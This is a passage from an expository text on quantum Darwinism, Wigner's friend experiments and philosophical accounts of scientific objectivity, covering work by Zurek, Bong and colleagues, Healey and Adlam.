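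The three observers would all have agreed if they had arranged beforehand to measure vertically. According to *Environment as a Witness*, many observers can learn about a quantum object directly only if they keep to measurements agreed in advance. But if all three had arranged to measure sideways, they might all have found the spin pointing left, even though it did not point left before Ruth measured it.

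### Quantum Darwinism

People rarely measure an object directly. Two photographers see the same tree by catching different light that has bounced off it, and neither disturbs the tree or the other's light. Physicists call everything around an object its environment. According to quantum Darwinism, a theory developed by physicist Wojciech Zurek, the environment carries many copies of some information about an object, and people experience this information as ordinary fact.

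Contact with the environment also makes superpositions unobservable in practice, a process called decoherence. The states that survive it, such as being in one place, are called pointer states. For example, if passing particles flip only when they meet a spin that is down, many particles will carry a record of whether the spin is up or down, but no small group of them will reveal whether it is left or right.

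Ollivier, Poulin and Zurek, in *Objective properties from subjective quantum states* (2004), define objectivity without assuming an underlying reality. A property is objective if it meets three conditions:

1. Many observers can find it out at the same time. The environment makes this possible by holding many copies, so each observer can read a different one.
2. They need no prior knowledge of the object. Ruth could measure the spin safely only if she knew that it was vertical, but someone who reads the environment leaves the spin alone and can try different measurements on different copies.
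3. They reach a consensus without prior agreement. The copies all concern the same property, so anyone who learns something from a small part of the environment learns about that property.

This is a constitutive reading of the agreement claim, but it requires only that observers could agree. A tree that nobody has seen counts as objective if the light around it carries enough copies of the information about its position. Niels Bohr had earlier tied objectivity to descriptions that people can communicate unambiguously. In *Interpreting the Quantum Wave Function in Terms of 'Interacting Faculties'*, de Ronde (2007) objects that agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because physics should also give an account of what exists. Quantum Darwinism partly answers this objection, since the copies are physical and explain why people agree.

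To count the copies, Ollivier and his colleagues divide the environment into N parts and find the smallest number m that typically holds nearly all the available information, say 90%. The number of copies, or redundancy, is

> R = N/m.

If the environment has 50 particles and any five are usually enough, there are ten copies, and ten observers can each read their own.

In their model, a spin interacts with 50 particles. Someone who could measure all 50 together could learn about the spin in almost any direction. But the environment holds many copies of the information only for directions within 0.23 radians, or about 13 degrees, of the pointer direction. A stronger or longer interaction changes the number of copies but hardly affects which direction the environment records.

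Ollivier and colleagues also prove that this selection holds in general. If one part of the environment fully revealed the vertical spin and another fully revealed the sideways spin, someone could learn both at once, which quantum theory forbids. So the environment can hold many complete copies of only one property, along with whatever follows from it.

In *Relative States and the Environment* (2007), Zurek calls the environment's testimony biased because it reveals only the states that the environment helped to select. Observers who rely on it all miss the same things, just as people with the same cones miss the same differences between lights. But unlike with the canals on Mars, a direct measurement would confirm what the observers agree on. If the copies indicate that the spin is up, measuring it vertically will also find it up.

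### Laboratory tests

Physicists test the theory by measuring how much information a part of the environment holds about an object. For a system with two pointer states, one good copy holds one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Larger parts should hold no more than this until they include nearly the whole environment, when quantum correlations raise the total to two bits.

Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025) used qubits, which are quantum systems with two basic states, 0 and 1, in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*. Two qubits represented an object, and ten represented its environment, like light scattering off it. The interactions varied at random, so the environment qubits copied information about the object imperfectly. As the environment grew from two qubits to six and then ten, the object's possible states gathered around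 the two pointer states. An observer could tell which pointer state the object was in by checking whether a group of environment qubits read mostly 0 or mostly 1.

In another test, one qubit was the object, four recorded information about it, and four more could disturb the recorders. Without disturbance, one recorder held about one bit of information about the object, and adding a second or third made little difference. All four together held 1.83 bits, close to the ideal two. The pattern remained under slight disturbance.

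Zhu and colleagues describe quantum Darwinism as experimentally validated. Their results strongly support the theory's calculations, but they chose interactions that would produce copies, so the experiment does not show how often natural environments produce them.

Not every interaction makes good copies. Doucet and Deffner (2026), in *From compatibility of measurements to exploring Quantum Darwinism on NISQ*, studied one object qubit and two environment qubits, with an added field that prevents the object from having stable pointer states. In such a model, a measurement on one part of the environment can be incompatible with a later measurement on another. They calculated a number that is zero when the two measurements are compatible, then tried to measure it on quantum computers made by IonQ and IBM:

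| Time between measurements (model units) | Exact value | IonQ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 2.87 |
| 2.21 | 0.55 | −0.33 | 1.80 |
| 3.66 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 1.53 |

IBM's values fall where they should rise, and one of IonQ's is negative, which is impossible in theory. More runs did not help, so Doucet and Deffner blame noise in the machines. An ordinary computer can easily simulate three qubits, but these quantum computers could not yet show whether observers in the simulated world would agree.

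### Thermodynamic limits on agreement

Many copies do not by themselves guarantee that observers will get the same result, because some of the information may be in quantum correlations that an observer cannot read from one part of the environment. Physicists responded with a stricter version of the theory, called strong quantum Darwinism. Candeloro, Debarba and Binder (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints on the Emergence of Intersubjectivity in Quantum Systems*, consider both versions too narrow, because they exclude measurements that destroy the object and describe only the final state, not the process of measuring. They propose a more general notion, "ideal intersubjectivity", with three conditions:

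- **Locality:** each observer measures only his or her own part of the environment.
- **Probability reproducibility:** each observer gets every result with the same probability as a direct measurement of the object would give.
- **Agreement:** observers never get different results in the same run.

The definition therefore covers a detector that absorbs the photon it measures. Observers may also describe what they see differently. *Towards objectivity of classical reference frames in quantum mechanics* (Korbicz, 2025) allows for observers who see the same thing except for differences due to their relative orientation, which is a kind of invariance.

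Ozawa proved that locality and exact reproducibility guarantee agreement. This is surprising because two fair coins each give heads half the time without always matching. The theorem holds because exact reproducibility requires the observers' records to be right for every state of the object. If both records always show "up" for a spin that is up and "down" for one that is down, quantum theory implies that they will also match for a superposition of the two.

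The third law of thermodynamics rules out perfect agreement. A perfect record has to start out blank, but no finite effort can cool anything to absolute zero, and a warmer record has some chance of starting out wrong. For two possible results, n observers can all agree with a probability of at most

> aⁿ + (1 − a)ⁿ,

where a is the probability that a record starts out in the right set of states. If a is 0.99, two observers can agree 98% of the time, ten observers 90% and a hundred only 37%.

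Larger records mostly solve the problem. If each observer reads five such particles and goes by the majority, the chance of a bad start falls to about one in 100,000, and a hundred observers can all agree 99.9% of the time. Everyday records contain far more particles. Stable records do require energy, and *Functional Information in Quantum Darwinism* (2025) derives a minimum heat for each one, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature.

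Candeloro and colleagues also find that interactions designed to produce the most agreement generally bias the results. Observers may then agree with one another but all get the result "up" more often than they should. In the terms used for diagnoses, the observers' results are reliable but not fully valid.

### Which object are they observing?

Chris Fields (2011), in *On the Ollivier-Poulin-Zurek definition of objectivity*, argues that observers cannot meet the 2004 definition without breaking its rules. The definition forbids prior knowledge and prior agreement, but observers must agree on which object they mean before they can agree about its position. Two people who both report "five centimetres" have not agreed if one measured a magnet and the other measured the box around it.

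In everyday life people can point at the magnet, but quantum Darwinism is supposed to explain ordinary objects from quantum theory alone, so it cannot assume that the world is already divided into magnets, boxes and observers. Fields argues that the laws of physics are the same wherever one draws the line between an object and its environment, so they do not determine where the line goes. Zurek himself had written that it is "far from clear how one can define systems" from a description of everything. Fields concludes that communities of observers who report to one another impose objectivity on the world.

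Ollivier and his colleagues recognise that their count of copies depends on how one divides the environment, which is part of the problem. They suggest dividing it by location, because forces act locally and observers are in different places. This is sensible, but it assumes that observers with locations already exist. Under a more modest version of the definition, people could agree beforehand on which object to observe, but not on what they would find. This version would no longer derive objectivity from quantum theory alone, but it would still explain why two photographers agree about where the tree is.

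Observers may also not share an understanding of what their results mean. *Objectivity, basis ambiguity, and the classical simulability of concordant quantum computation* (2025) distinguishes agreeing on a label from agreeing on a state. Everyone may get "result 1" and correctly predict that others will too, without knowing whether 1 stands for up or left. To find out, they need to know how the object interacted with its environment. Similarly, the matching readings of Regnault's air thermometers did not establish which temperature a reading stood for.

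### Wigner's friend

The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a laboratory sealed so well that no copies of a measurement result get out. Inside, a friend measures a spin that is in an equal superposition of up and down, and sees one result, say up. Wigner, outside, treats the whole laboratory as a quantum object and calculates that it is in a superposition of "the spin is up and my friend saw up" and "the spin is down and my friend saw down".

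The superposition reflects more than Wigner's ignorance. Bong, Utreras-Alarcón and colleagues (2019) explain in *Testing the reality of Wigner's friend's observations* that he could in principle test for it by measuring the whole laboratory. If the laboratory is in a superposition, the test will always succeed. If the friend's measurement had left the laboratory in one condition or the other, the test would succeed only half the time.

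If a hundred people in the laboratory read copies of the friend's result, the result would be objective for them by the 2004 definition, but not for Wigner, who has no access to a copy. As with the agreement claim, whether the result is objective depends on who belongs to the group U.

Časlav Brukner extended the story to two laboratories, with Charlie and Debbie inside and Alice and Bob outside. Charlie and Debbie each measure one of two entangled particles, whose results are correlated even when the particles are far apart. Brukner showed that quantum predictions conflict with the combination of free choice, locality and observer-independent facts. But his "facts" included the results of measurements that Alice and Bob could have made but did not. Physicists already had reasons to doubt that such results exist, so one could reject them and still accept what Charlie saw.

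Bong and colleagues avoid this weakness by assuming facts only about results that somebody observed. Their three assumptions are:

- **Absoluteness of observed events:** an observed result is a single real event, not one that is real only relative to someone.
- **No superdeterminism:** what people freely choose to measure is not correlated with earlier events.
- **Locality:** a choice does not change the probability of a distant result that no light signal from it could reach.

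The simplest version needs only one friend. Alice can open the laboratory and ask Charlie for his result, C. Or she can reverse everything that happened inside, which erases his memory, and measure the particle herself to get A. Far away, Bob makes one of two measurements, B or B′. Every result is +1 or −1. If all three assumptions hold, then

> ⟨CB⟩ + ⟨CB′⟩ + ⟨AB⟩ − ⟨AB′⟩ ≤ 2,

where the brackets mean the average of the product over many runs.

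To see why, take the runs in which Charlie saw +1. Absoluteness implies that such runs exist even among those where Alice erased his memory, and the assumption of no superdeterminism implies that they are equally common whatever Alice and Bob choose. In these runs the first two terms are just Bob's average results, b and b′, which by locality do not depend on what Alice does. The further apart the averages of two results are, the less often the results can match, so if Alice's average is a, ⟨AB⟩ is at most 1 − |a − b|. Similarly, −⟨AB′⟩ is at most 1 − |a + b′|. The total is therefore at most 2 + b + b′ − |a − b| − |a + b′|. This can't exceed 2, because b + b′ equals (b − a) + (a + b′). The same holds when Charlie saw −1.

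Quantum theory predicts a value of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. So if it applies to a laboratory with Charlie in it, at least one assumption is false. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, give the same two figures for the theorem John Bell published in 1964, but Bell's theorem needs a further assumption. Many physicists avoid its conclusion by accepting that distant results can be correlated without a common cause that fully explains them. That doesn't help here, because this derivation doesn't assume such a cause. Haddara and Cavalcanti (2022), in *A possibilistic no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox*, prove a version that uses only which results are possible, not their probabilities.

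Interpretations of quantum theory differ over which assumption to give up. The many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe, gives up absoluteness. So does QBism, which treats quantum theory as a guide to one person's expectations. Bohmian mechanics, in which particles always have definite positions, gives up locality. Some physicists would give up free choice, but Bong and his colleagues say no theory of that kind yet reproduces all of quantum theory's predictions.

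Collapse theories can keep all three assumptions, because they imply that superpositions break down before they reach anything as large as Charlie. Experiments can test these theories by looking for the breakdown. FQxI's *What kills Schrödinger's cat?* reported in September 2026 that an underground experiment had ruled out a pioneering theory linking gravity to the loss of quantum behaviour. That result does not rule out every form of collapse.

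### Photons as observers

Bong and his colleagues also carried out an experiment with pairs of photons, using a photon's path in place of Charlie. An optical device sent each photon along one of two paths depending on its polarisation, so the path recorded the polarisation. To "ask Charlie", they inserted a mirror that revealed the path. To erase his record, they recombined the paths and then measured the polarisation.

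The experimenters made the photons' entanglement purer in steps. At a purity of about 0.80, the photons broke Bell's limits but none of the new ones. At 0.87 they broke one of the new limits, and at the highest purities they broke all the types tested. The results at 0.80 are compatible with the new assumptions but not with Bell's, which confirms that the new assumptions are weaker.

But hardly anyone thinks a photon's path is an observer. Someone who believes in absolute events can say that no event occurred until a detector clicked. Bong and his colleagues accept this, and conclude only that either an assumption is false or photon paths are not observers. Their experiment also left loopholes that physicists have closed in Bell tests. For example, the two sides were too close together to rule out a signal between them, and the experimenters did not make a new choice of measurements for each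 pair of photons.

The friend cannot in practice be human, because Alice would have to reverse the motion of every particle in the laboratory. Bong and his colleagues suggest an artificial intelligence running on a large quantum computer, which would be easier to reverse. People would still have to decide whether the program was an observer.

### Healey's limited objectivity

The philosopher Richard Healey accepts that facts in these stories depend on a physical context, but denies that this threatens science. In *Scientific Objectivity and Its Limits*, he argues that "the friend saw up" is true when people assess it inside the sealed laboratory, and that people outside cannot assess it. The statement is never true in one context and false in another, so Wigner and his friend do not contradict each other.

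Healey compares this to Wittgenstein's question of how anyone on Earth could say that it is five o'clock on the sun. People can give such a sentence a meaning because their theory of space and time covers both places. But in the Wigner's friend story, quantum theory supplies no context that covers both laboratories while they remain isolated. Healey also thinks people need the idea of truth partly to settle disagreements within a community. If a community splits into groups that can't interact, each group can use the idea internally, but it has no use between the groups.

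Healey therefore distinguishes two kinds of objectivity. Transcendent objectivity is the view from nowhere, which he says nobody could attain in the thought experiment. Immanent objectivity requires only that a claim be equally true, or equally false, in every context where people actually assess it. The friend's result would not be objective even in this weaker sense. But he argues that physical obstacles will always prevent anyone from carrying out the thought experiment, so everyone in fact shares one context, and ordinary data are immanently objective.

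This is a stronger standard than agreement among many people, because a single actual context with a different verdict would violate it. It also makes objectivity depend on what people can build. If someone ran Bong's experiment with a program that was clearly an observer, the program's results would not be objective even in Healey's limited sense. A thermometer reading in an ordinary laboratory would be unaffected, because countless copies of it would already have spread too far for anyone to erase.

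### Adlam on comparing results

Adlam (2023), in *Does Science need Intersubjectivity?*, argues that some interpretations of quantum theory undermine the evidence for the theory. On these interpretations, each measurement has one result for each observer, observer-independent facts about results either don't exist or can't be described by anyone, and quantum theory needs no additions. She includes QBism and some versions of the relational interpretation, and counts Brukner and Healey among the defenders of such views.

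Suppose Alice measures a spin, and Bob then measures the same spin and asks her what she saw. Adlam separates two principles that people easily confuse:

- **Shared facts:** the answer Bob hears is what Alice actually recorded.
- **Internally consistent descriptions:** the answer Bob hears matches his own measurement of the spin.

The consistency principle follows from quantum theory, but the principle of shared facts does not. Without the second principle, Alice may have seen up while Bob finds down and hears her say "down". If nothing connected their results and each was equally likely to be up or down, the results would match in about 50 of 100 runs, but Bob would hear Alice confirm his result in all 100. He would hear this whatever she had seen, so he could learn nothing about her results from her apparent agreement.

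Physicists rely on one another's results to test quantum theory, and Popper's demand for repeatable tests assumes that they can learn what others found. If the interpretations Adlam criticises were correct, each physicist could at best confirm that the theory describes his or her own experience. Adlam doubts even that, because these interpretations do not explain what makes today's observer the same as yesterday's. If Adlam is right, physicists can't trust their own notes of earlier results either. They would then have no good reason to believe quantum theory, and so no reason to believe an interpretation of it.

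Healey can reply that people who share a physical context also share facts. Adlam can fairly ask what guarantees this if quantum theory is complete and describes results only relative to observers. Quantum Darwinism seems to offer only a partial answer. Alice and Bob read copies of the same record, but the calculations guarantee only that the copies match within one description. Zhu and his colleagues say that observers always agree "if they are in the same branch", which leaves open why Alice and Bob would be in the same branch.

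Adlam accepts using quantum theory to make predictions while leaving open what lies behind it, but she objects to claiming that nothing lies behind it or that nobody could ever describe what does. She proposes adding some observer-independent structure that makes one person's record available to others, and she thinks the relational interpretation can accommodate this. Alice's record would then determine what Bob hears, and their agreement would be evidence about the spin.
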